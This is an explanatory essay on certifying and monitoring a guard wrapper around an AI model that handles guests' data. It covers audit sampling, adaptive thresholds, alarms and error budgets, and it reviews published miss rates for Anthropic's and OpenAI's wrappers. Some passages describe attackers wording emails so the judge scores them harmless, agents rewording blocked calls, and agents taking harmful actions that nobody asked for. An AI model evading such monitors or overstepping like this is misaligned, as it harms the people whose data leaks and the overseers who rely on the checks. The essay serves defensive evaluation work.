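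In another test, Ray checked whether judges take account of who gave an instruction. He made 123 pairs of tool calls with identical text, where the instruction came from the user in one call and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge with 3 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 56% of pairs, counting ties as half, and a judge with 7 billion did so in 97%. A judge that ignored the source would score 50%. The firm can run this test on its own judge, but a good score wouldn't put an upper limit on η̄.

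Attack tests can't supply that limit either. Each successful attack shows that η̄ is at least a certain size, but however many attacks fail, another might still work. For rules that a program can check exactly, the firm doesn't need to estimate η̄. The gate that caps daily transfers reads only the recipient, the amount and the date, so text elsewhere in an email can't change its decision. For judged rules, the firm has to assume a value of η̄ or state that its bound doesn't cover attackers. Singh proves more generally that a finite assessment cannot bound the harm from an adversary whose behaviour changes after certification.

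## Monitoring the failure rate after deployment

Once the assistant is deployed, the firm can check real episodes instead of guessing how much they differ from those in the test. Each check takes a reviewer's time, so the firm can review only some episodes. Before deployment, it has to choose which episodes to audit, find out how long a label takes to arrive, and decide what the assistant will do when the alarm sounds.

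If nobody has decided what to do after an alarm, the assistant keeps sending emails while people discuss it. The firm might require a person to approve every email that names a guest until someone finds the cause. That rule changes the wrapped system, so the labels collected before the alarm no longer describe it, and the monitor has to start again.

### Audits and missing labels

The simplest plan is to audit a random 10% of finished episodes. Complaints can't replace random audits, because a guest whose data went to a stranger may never find out.

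The firm can audit some episodes with higher probability than others if it corrects for this in its estimate. Suppose 100 of the day's 1,000 episodes contained a call that scored just below the blocking threshold. The firm audits half of these and 5% of the other 900. It finds three violations in the first group and one in the second. It weights each violation by one divided by the episode's audit probability, so the estimated total is 3/0.5 + 1/0.05 = 26 violations, a failure rate of 2.6%. This estimate is unbiased if every episode has some chance of an audit and the firm sets that chance before it knows the outcome. But the single violation in the second group accounts for 20 of the 26, so the estimate will vary a lot from day to day.

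Audits of finished episodes are enough to estimate the failure rate, because only executed actions can be violations. To measure how well the judge works, reviewers also have to label a random sample of blocked calls, since the audits never include the outcomes of those calls. Reviewers can label them without executing them.

Suppose the assistant proposes 100,000 calls in a week, and the wrapper allows 97,000 and blocks 3,000. Reviewers label 1,940 allowed calls and find 4 violations, which suggests about 200 among all allowed calls. They also label 300 blocked calls and find 180 violations, which suggests about 1,800 among all blocked calls. The wrapper missed about 200 of 2,000 attempted violations, a miss rate of 10%, and blocked about 1,200 of 98,000 compliant calls, a false-block rate of 1.2%. Without the blocked sample, the firm could estimate the number of misses but not whether the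 agent had attempted 300 violations or 3,000. The miss rate is uncertain because it depends on only four observed misses. If the calls are independent, its 95% interval runs from about 3% to 22%, even if the estimate of 1,800 blocked violations is exact.

A label on a blocked call doesn't show what the assistant would have done next if the call had gone through. The firm could find out by letting some blocked calls through in a sandbox, but not with a real guest's data.

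### Adaptive conformal inference

One use for the labels is to adjust the wrapper's threshold continually. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a rule for this in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. Applied to the wrapper, it works through the attempted violations in order. Before violation t, the wrapper calibrates its threshold to a miss rate of αₜ. Afterwards it sets

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

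where α is the target, errₜ is 1 if the wrapper allowed the violation and 0 if it blocked it, and γ is a step size. With a 5% target and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the level αₜ by 0.95 percentage points, and each blocked violation raises it by 0.05 points. At a level of zero or below, the wrapper blocks everything.

Adding up the updates over T violations shows that the observed miss rate is exactly

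α + (α₁ − αₜ₌ₜ₊₁)/(γT),

where the second α in the bracket is the level after the last violation. The level can't fall below −γ, because the wrapper misses nothing once it reaches zero, and for a similar reason it can't rise above 1 + γ. The observed miss rate therefore differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

With a starting level of 5%, the difference is at most 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 attempted violations and 0.96 points after 10,000. The proof assumes nothing about where the violations come from, so the bound holds even if an attacker chooses them.

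The average miss rate can be on target even when the misses come all at once. Suppose the wrapper blocks the first 190 violations, which raises the level from 5% to 14.5%. An attacker then finds a wording that the judge scores as harmless, and the next ten violations all get through. Those ten misses bring the level back down to 5%, and the miss rate over all 200 violations is 10/200, which equals the 5% target. The wrapper was more lenient during each of the ten misses than at the start, because its earlier successes had raised the level.

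The firm could cancel the ten calls if they were restaurant bookings, but it could not take back emails containing guests' health details, and a stricter threshold afterwards wouldn't help those guests. For irreversible actions, the firm can limit the length of a run directly, for example with an exact gate that lets the agent send at most three emails naming a guest between audits.

A larger step size shortens such runs but makes the wrapper erratic. With γ = 0.1, one miss lowers the level from 5% to −4.5%, and the wrapper then blocks every call until it has stopped ten more violations. If 2% of calls are violations, the assistant can do no work for about 500 calls.

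The rule also needs labels for blocked calls, because only blocked violations raise the level. If the firm learned only about the violations the wrapper missed, the level would keep falling until the wrapper blocked every call.

In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty for Continuous Agent Evaluation*, Gao, Wang and Yu used adaptive conformal inference to forecast the quality scores of 50 AI agents. After a new release of an agent, the forecast intervals for its scores widened by 35% and later narrowed, as they should, but the forecasts did not cover safety violations.

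### An alarm for the failure rate

To detect when the failure rate has passed a limit, the firm can reverse the betting game from the sequential tests. The sceptic tries to refute the hypothesis that the failure rate is at most 1%, and she bets on a rate of 3%. She starts with $1. Each audited violation multiplies her money by 0.03/0.01, or 3, and each clean audit multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. The alarm sounds when she reaches $20. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5% if every audited episode has a failure probability of at most 1%, given what came before.

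Kotte gives a more general version, in which each audit multiplies the money by 1 + κ(r − α), where α is the limit, r is a loss between 0 and 1, and κ is a bet between 0 and 1/α. The sceptic's bet on 3% corresponds to κ = 2.02. Because r can be a fraction, the firm could also monitor the average amount lost per episode, as a share of a fixed maximum. Unaudited episodes leave the money unchanged, so the firm can change the audit rate from day to day, as long as it still picks episodes at random.

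The table shows approximate average times to an alarm at 1,000 episodes a day, if the sceptic has $1 when the failure rate rises.

| Failure rate after the rise | Audited episodes | Days, auditing 2% | Days, auditing 10% | Days, auditing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,700 | 85 | 17 | 1.7 |
| 3% | 260 | 13 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 96 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 38 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

With 10% audits, a rise in the failure rate to 10% causes about 40 violations before the alarm, and a rise to 2% causes about 340 because it takes much longer to detect. With this bet, evidence of a rise accumulates in the long run only if the failure rate is above about 1.8%, so a smaller rise may never set off the alarm. The lack of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the rate is below 1%.

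The time to an alarm is inversely proportional to the audit rate. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proves a similar result for a gate that must collect evidence before it releases a language model's answers. If the gate checks a random fraction π of the answers, the bound on the expected waiting time grows by a factor of 1/π. In a test on mathematics problems, the gate needed 70 answers on average to approve its first threshold when it checked all of them, and 138 when it checked half.

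Late labels add to these times. If an audit takes three days and the failure rate has risen to 3%, the delay alone allows another 90 violations. Labels can also arrive out of order. If reviewers recognise an obvious violation in a minute but need an hour to clear an episode, the violations come in first and may cause a false alarm. The firm avoids this by settling the bets in the order the episodes occurred.

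After a long quiet period, the sceptic takes longer to reach $20 when the failure rate rises. Suppose the rate is 0.5% and the firm audits 100 episodes a day. After ten days, she typically has less than a millionth of a dollar left. If the rate then rises to 3%, she needs about 1,380 audited episodes to reach $20, which takes 14 days instead of the 2.6 it would take without the quiet period.

The firm can top the sceptic's money up to $1 whenever it falls below that, but this replaces the 5% limit on false alarms with a limit on how often they occur. To see why, imagine that a new sceptic with $1 joins at every audited episode. As long as the failure rate is at most 1%, their combined money grows by at most $1 per episode on average, so it takes at least 36,500 episodes on average to reach $36,500. The topped-up sceptic never has more than all of them together, so if the alarm sounds when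 she reaches $36,500, false alarms come at least a year apart on average, at 100 audits a day. The alarm is slower, however, and now takes up to about 830 audited episodes, or 8.3 days, to detect a rise to 3%.

### Testing exchangeability itself

The firm can also use the judge's scores alone to test whether new episodes are exchangeable with old ones. Vladimir Vovk and two colleagues proposed such tests in 2003. The firm ranks each new score among all the scores so far. If the episodes are exchangeable and the firm breaks ties at random, every rank is equally likely, whatever the earlier ranks were. A sceptic can therefore bet that some ranks are more likely than others.

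Suppose the firm has 10,000 past episodes and records the highest score in each. Under exchangeability, a new episode has a 10% chance of ranking in the top tenth. The sceptic doubles her money when it does and keeps 8/9 of it when it doesn't. The bet is fair because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. If a model update raises the share of episodes in the top tenth to 30%, a sceptic who starts with $1 at the update reaches $20 after about 26 episodes. At 1,000 episodes a day, that takes less than an hour, and the episodes don't need to be labelled.

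The alarm shows only that something has changed, so a rush of Christmas bookings could set it off without a single violation. The test can also miss a rise in the failure rate, because an attacker who writes emails that the judge rates as harmless may leave the scores looking normal. If the firm runs the test on audited outcomes instead, it can detect a rise from 0.2% to 0.6%, which a monitor with a 1% limit would not flag, but it has to wait for labels.

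This makes the test most useful as a trigger for more audits. The firm could audit 2% of episodes normally and all of them for two days after an exchangeability alarm. Two days would be long enough, on average, to detect a rise in the failure rate to 2%.

### Sixteen transfers between data sets

Kotte compared a fixed threshold, an adaptive rule and a monitor on data that had changed abruptly. In 12 of the 16 runs, language models picked out names in social media posts or Wikipedia, but the thresholds were calibrated on news text. In the other four, the models answered questions, and the data changed from trivia to Google searches. None of the runs involved an agent. The target was an average loss of at most 10% among released outputs, but without a gate, the models' average loss on the new data was between 40% and 84%.

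The fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of 16 runs, as did the adaptive rule at each of seven step sizes. Each method met the target in its other two runs by withholding almost every output. A monitor that received a label for every output, including the withheld ones, met the target in all 16 runs by withholding practically everything. This was more than the minimum-abstention bound requires, since under that bound any method would have had to withhold between a third and five sixths of the outputs to meet the target.

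Kotte also ran the monitor on easier targets. With a limit of 40%, one model's outputs on social media posts stayed within the limit while the monitor released 56% of them. This is better evidence that the monitor can be useful after a shift, but it comes from a single run.

The result for the adaptive rule is weak evidence about the method of Gibbs and Candès. As printed, Kotte's update lowers the score needed for release after an error, which makes the gate more lenient, whereas the usual rule makes it stricter. This could explain why one run released 99% of its outputs with an average loss of 53%. The usual rule might have missed the target too, because Kotte's feedback counts a withheld output as a loss of zero. If a gate holds the average loss over all outputs at 10% but releases only a quarter of them, the average loss among the released outputs is 40%.

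Kotte argues that labels on released outputs alone can't guarantee the target under an arbitrary shift. The gate has to decide before the result is known, so an adversary can make the first released output wrong, which makes the failure rate among released outputs 100%. But the same adversary also defeats a gate with full feedback, for the same reason. The full-feedback guarantee concerns the average risk of past outputs above a given threshold, and the next output can be much worse. In practice, the extra labels make it possible to check whether a more lenient threshold would be safe without releasing anything at that threshold.

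### Conformal selective acting

Khosravi and Huo's gate uses this advantage. For each of 15 confidence thresholds, it runs a separate bet against the hypothesis that the answers released at that threshold fail too often. Once a bet has won enough, the gate approves that threshold, and it always uses the most lenient threshold approved so far. An automatic checker grades every answer, including the withheld ones. If it graded only the released answers, the gate could never approve a threshold more lenient than its current one.

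To test performance under shift, Khosravi and Huo put medical exam questions and school mathematics problems into unfavourable orders, such as from easy to hard. They used 16 combinations of order and limit, with ten streams each. The table shows how many streams exceeded the limit at some point, and in how many combinations the method released nothing.

| Method | Streams over the limit | Combinations with nothing released |
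|---|---|---|
| Conformal selective acting | 0 of 160 | 9 of 16 |
| Conformal risk control, fixed threshold | 36 of 160 | 9 of 16 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 135 of 160 | 0 of 16 |
| Release everything | 160 of 160 | 0 of 16 |

The gate released no answers in nine of the combinations, although the paper's abstract calls the method "non-refusing" in all of them. A gate that releases nothing can't exceed the limit, so only the other seven combinations, with 70 streams, show that the method can release answers and stay within the limit.

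The tests are easier than the firm's problem in several ways. The shifted streams contain the same questions in a different order, so a given confidence score is as reliable as before over a whole stream. An attacker who fools the judge would make the scores less reliable. The standard settings also exclude the first 500 released answers from the violation count, and 500 emails could do a lot of harm.

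The guarantee allows the failure rate to exceed the limit by a margin that shrinks as more answers are released. In a live test on mathematics with a 40% limit, the model received further training between batches, and the running failure rate reached 57.7% after the first 500 releases. Khosravi and Huo counted no violation because the excess was within the allowed margin.

The proof also assumes that a safe threshold stays safe, and the basic version never withdraws an approval. A second version restarts at fixed times and withdraws all approvals. It then needs about 100 to 400 answers to approve a threshold again. The firm would want this version because a model update can suddenly make a safe threshold unsafe.

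These experiments tested answers to questions, where withholding one answer doesn't change the next question. But when the wrapper blocks an email, the assistant may reword it and try again. The experiments also used a program as the checker. It graded every answer at almost no cost, whereas the firm would have to pay people to label its blocked emails.

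## Combining the errors into one claim

The firm has tested its assistant, measured its scorer and formed an opinion about how deployment will differ from the test. A customer deciding whether to rely on the assistant wants one limit on its failure rate, with enough detail to check it.

### Separate data for design, calibration and testing

The firm needs separate sets of labelled data for designing the wrapper (by rewording the judge's instructions, for example), calibrating its threshold, and testing the assembled system.

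Violations the firm used for design are no longer exchangeable with future ones. The firm has adjusted the judge to them, so the judge will tend to score them higher than new violations, and calibrating on them will make the threshold too lenient. Testing on the calibration data causes a similar error, unless the calculation allows for the choice of threshold. If a test reveals a violation and the firm changes the wrapper to prevent it, those test episodes become design data, so the new version needs a fresh test. Emails from one thread should all go into the same set, because a near-copy of a design case is weak evidence about new cases.

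Auto mode's 17% miss rate has this weakness. Anthropic used its collection of real overstepping actions to compare designs and tune the wrapper's first stage, and it measured the 17% on the same kind of data. The rate on new actions may therefore be higher.

In a later exercise, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks to learn from, then retested the improved wrapper on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The improved wrapper caught about half of the unseen attacks that the previous version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the previous version had caught. The published miss rates, which fell from 12% to 7%, combine the unseen attacks with the shared ones. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also started at 12%, these changes would have brought it down to about 7.8%.

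### Choosing among 20 wrappers

Suppose the firm tests 20 candidate wrappers on 3,911 episodes each. If it had tested only one wrapper and seen no failures, it could claim a failure rate below 0.1% with 98% confidence. But if all 20 have a true failure rate of 0.1% and the tests are independent, there is a 33% chance that at least one completes its test without a failure. A firm that picks that wrapper and reports 98% confidence overstates its confidence, because it hasn't accounted for the other 19 tests.

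The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates and a total error of 2%, each candidate gets an allowed error of 0.1%. By the union bound, the probability of wrongly passing any of them is at most 20 × 0.1% = 2%, even if all the tests use the same tasks. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, each candidate needs 6,905 episodes without a failure. If the firm has run only 3,911 episodes per candidate and one candidate had no failures, the corrected upper limit on that candidate's failure rate is 0.18% instead of 0.1%.

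The count has to include every wrapper tested on those data, even those the firm abandoned, and every combination of settings. A wrapper with ten possible thresholds for emails and ten for payments has 100 combinations, each of which would need 8,513 clean episodes. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) describes a procedure for models with several thresholds, which treats each combination as a separate hypothesis. The procedure computes its p-values from Hoeffding's inequality, which is again too loose for rare failures. For 3,911 clean episodes and a limit of 0.1%, the inequality gives a p-value of 0.99, while the exact binomial p-value is 0.02.

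The correction also makes the limits hold for all the passing candidates at once, as *Learn then Test* explains, so the firm can choose any of them, such as the one with the lowest false-block rate on the same data.

Choosing a wrapper first and testing it afterwards usually takes fewer episodes. Running 20 candidates for 6,905 episodes each takes 138,100. If the firm compares them on 100 episodes each and tests only the winner on 3,911 new ones, it needs 5,911 episodes and no correction for multiple tests. The fixed-order testing described earlier for thresholds also works for whole wrappers, and *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) notes that it avoids the penalty for multiple tests.

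A short comparison may not find the best wrapper, though. Ray compared 22 judges with a reference judge and adjusted for the number of comparisons. None was demonstrably better, although the highest area under the curve was 0.858, compared with 0.813 for the reference judge. The median detectable difference was 0.104. If the firm picks a worse wrapper, it loses some performance, but the limit from the fresh test is still valid.

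### A complete error budget

The firm picks one wrapper and runs 3,911 new episodes, and its scorer detects no violation. The full claim needs three inputs:

1. The rate of detected violations, u, is below 0.1%, with 98% confidence, because 0.999^3911 is 2.0%.
2. The scorer's sensitivity, s, is at least 0.9, with 98% confidence. The firm can show this with 38 known violations if the scorer catches all of them, or with 56 if it misses one.
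3. The density ratio, M, is at most 2, with 99% confidence. No kind of episode is more than twice as likely in deployment as in the test.

Dividing by the sensitivity allows for violations that the scorer missed, and multiplying by the density ratio allows for the shift:

failure rate in deployment ≤ M × u/s = 2 × 0.1%/0.9 = 0.22%.

The three inputs have error probabilities of 2%, 2% and 1%. By the union bound, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most 5%, so the combined claim has at least 95% confidence. The failure-rate limit is equivalent to at most about 2,200 expected failures in a million episodes, or about two a day at 1,000 episodes a day.

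The budget also assumes that the scorer raises no false alarms, though the upper limit would hold even if it did.

The firm should divide the 5% before the test. If it had allowed 3% for the test and 1% for the sensitivity, the same clean result would have given a limit of 0.20%, and the firm would have needed 44 known violations instead of 38. It would need 8,692 clean episodes to lower the limit to 0.1% with the original division.

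An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.01% has a 68% chance of completing 3,911 clean episodes, and one with a rate of 0.05% has only a 14% chance. A certification procedure can limit false assurances and still reject good systems. In one of Singh's experiments, a procedure met its limit on false assurances because it certified nothing, although it was supposed to certify at least 80% of the clean systems.

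### Which inputs are measured

Only the detected rate comes directly from the test. It still depends on random sampling and a full reset between episodes, both of which a reviewer can check in the logs.

The sensitivity is partly measured and partly a matter of judgement. The test produced no detected violations, so the 38 known ones must come from elsewhere, such as earlier versions of the wrapper or ones staff planted in finished logs. The firm has to judge whether these are as easy to recognise as the ones its scorer might have missed. People must also have found them without the scorer's help, because if the firm collected only violations the scorer had flagged, the scorer would catch all 38 however poor it was.

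The density ratio is mostly a matter of judgement. The firm can count task types and check that bookings, which made up 10% of the test, don't exceed 20% of deployment. It can't count attacks that nobody has written yet or predict how the next model will behave. So the 99% is the firm's belief, which a customer may not share. The firm can avoid this problem by stating the ratio as a condition, as in "below 0.22% at 96% confidence, if the density ratio is at most 2".

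The table shows what happens when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Limit on the failure rate | Expected failures per million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22% | 2,200 |
| One detected violation in 3,911 episodes | 0.33% | 3,300 |
| Sensitivity of at least 0.5 | 0.40% | 4,000 |
| 1,000 clean episodes instead of 3,911 | 0.87% | 8,700 |
| Density ratio of at most 10 | 1.1% | 11,000 |
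| 1% of deployment episodes of a kind missing from the test | 1.2% | 12,000 |

More testing on the old tasks can't reduce the percentage point that the missing kind adds in the last row. If the firm can't put any limit on the shift, the limit on the failure rate is 100%.

### What the claim should contain

Ray proposes a minimum reporting standard for wrappers, which he calls an evaluation contract. It has four parts:

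- the language in which the rules are written, the facts the wrapper can look up, and the data it trusts, such as the clock
- the target miss rate and false-block rate
- whether the agent can see that the wrapper has blocked a call, with paired reruns that can reveal changes in its behaviour
- the calibration population, the exchangeability assumption, and the margin allowed for attackers

The second part rules out reporting only the area under the curve.

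Ray's standard covers any certificate for a wrapper. For a limit on the failure rate, the firm also has to identify the exact system it tested and say what would end the claim. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, suggests a similar template that includes a description of the model, tools and memory, a threat model, and the conditions for rolling back a deployment. For the firm's assistant, a complete claim could look like this:

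| Item | The firm's statement |
|---|---|
| Rule | No email with personal data goes to anyone off the approved list within 20 proposals |
| Population | Tasks drawn at random from last year's log, which contains hardly any attacks |
| Wrapped system | Versions of the model, prompt, tools and judge, with the threshold |
| Operating point | Miss rate and false-block rate at that threshold, and share of tasks completed |
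| Closed-loop evidence | 3,911 complete episodes in which the agent saw every refusal, with no violation detected |
| Assumptions | Independent episodes, sensitivity of at least 0.9, density ratio of at most 2 |
| Result | Failure rate below 0.22%, with at least 95% confidence |
| The claim ends if | Any listed version changes, the agent gets a new tool, bookings exceed 20% of tasks, or the audit alarm sounds |

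The firm shouldn't withdraw the claim after a single violation in deployment, because the limit allows about two a day. It should still investigate the violation, which may be of a kind the test didn't include.

The stated result also needs to make clear what its limit covers. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false detections among 20 components. This gives an upper limit of 13.9%, which the paper says applies to its sampling frame and not to new kinds of component. A finer count of the same results, 0 of 54, would give a limit of 5.4%, but the paper calls this count descriptive and bases its claim on the 20 components. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) gives exact binomial limits for a fixed set of cases that were not sampled from a larger population, and says that these are not population intervals.

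### What developers report

A developer's counterpart to the firm's claim is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has this form, but it words its main claims as degrees of likelihood. It says that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment "is likely to be mitigated", and it qualifies another claim with "somewhat likely". A reviewer can't combine these phrases with the union bound, which requires numerical probabilities.

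Developers publish figures for particular wrappers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's wrapper for its coding agent, Codex, in which a second agent reviews any action that would go outside the sandbox. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for the model Claude Opus 5 reports attacks on the model with and without safeguards, which include probes that check incoming text for hidden instructions.

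| Wrapper and test | Result | Number of cases | Source of the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, overstepping actions | 17% missed | 52 | Employees' sessions, chosen because someone had denied or flagged the action |
| Auto mode, Apollo's attacks | 7% missed | Not stated | Synthetic attacks, some of them used to improve the wrapper |
| Auto-review, overstepping actions | 9.7% missed | Not stated | Synthetic |
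| Auto-review, hidden instructions | 0.7% missed | Not stated | Synthetic |
| Claude Opus 5 with probes, coding | 0.18% of attacks succeeded | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Scenarios on which the attacker had trained |
| Claude Opus 5 with auto mode, browser | No attack succeeded | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Environments chosen by Anthropic |

None of these figures comes with a confidence interval, and according to the system card, the rankings in its tables ignore the margin of error. Where the number of cases is known, a reader can calculate an interval. For the 17%, or 9 of 52 actions, the 95% interval is 8% to 30%. In the coding test, at least one attack succeeded in 4 of the 40 scenarios, so the interval is 3% to 24% per scenario. For the browser test, the upper limit is 2.3% per scenario. All three calculations treat the cases as random samples from some population, which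 they were not.

No such calculation is possible for Auto-review. Its 0.7% miss rate could mean one miss in 150 cases, with an interval reaching 3.7%, or 70 in 10,000, with an interval reaching 0.9%. The miss rate also depends heavily on which attacks the rule covers. The 0.7% covers attacks that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate rose to 9.8%, though they considered most of the extra misses not serious enough to block. They warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security.

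A failure rate also depends on how often the agent proposes something dangerous. In an example based on OpenAI's internal use, Auto-review denied 7 of 10,000 actions. If all seven were dangerous and the wrapper missed 9.7% of dangerous actions, it would let through about 0.75 dangerous actions per 10,000. But nobody has reported how many of the denials were correct, and the 9.7% comes from synthetic cases. Auto-review also doesn't check actions inside the sandbox.

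Anthropic's August announcement comes closer to a failure rate in deployment. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it examined or what share of all sessions the pipeline flagged, so readers can't calculate a rate across all sessions. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

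Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 calls the model's cyber safeguards "comparably robust" to those on another model. Its summary of agent safety covers tests run without Anthropic's production safeguards, so those results describe the unwrapped model.

Outside tests can give different results. The independent evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, in which no attack succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, also tested Auto-review. With Auto-review, 5.83% of the 720 attacks succeeded, compared with 19.03% when the same OpenAI model ran without a reviewer. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, so the 5.83% figure may not apply to the version people now use.
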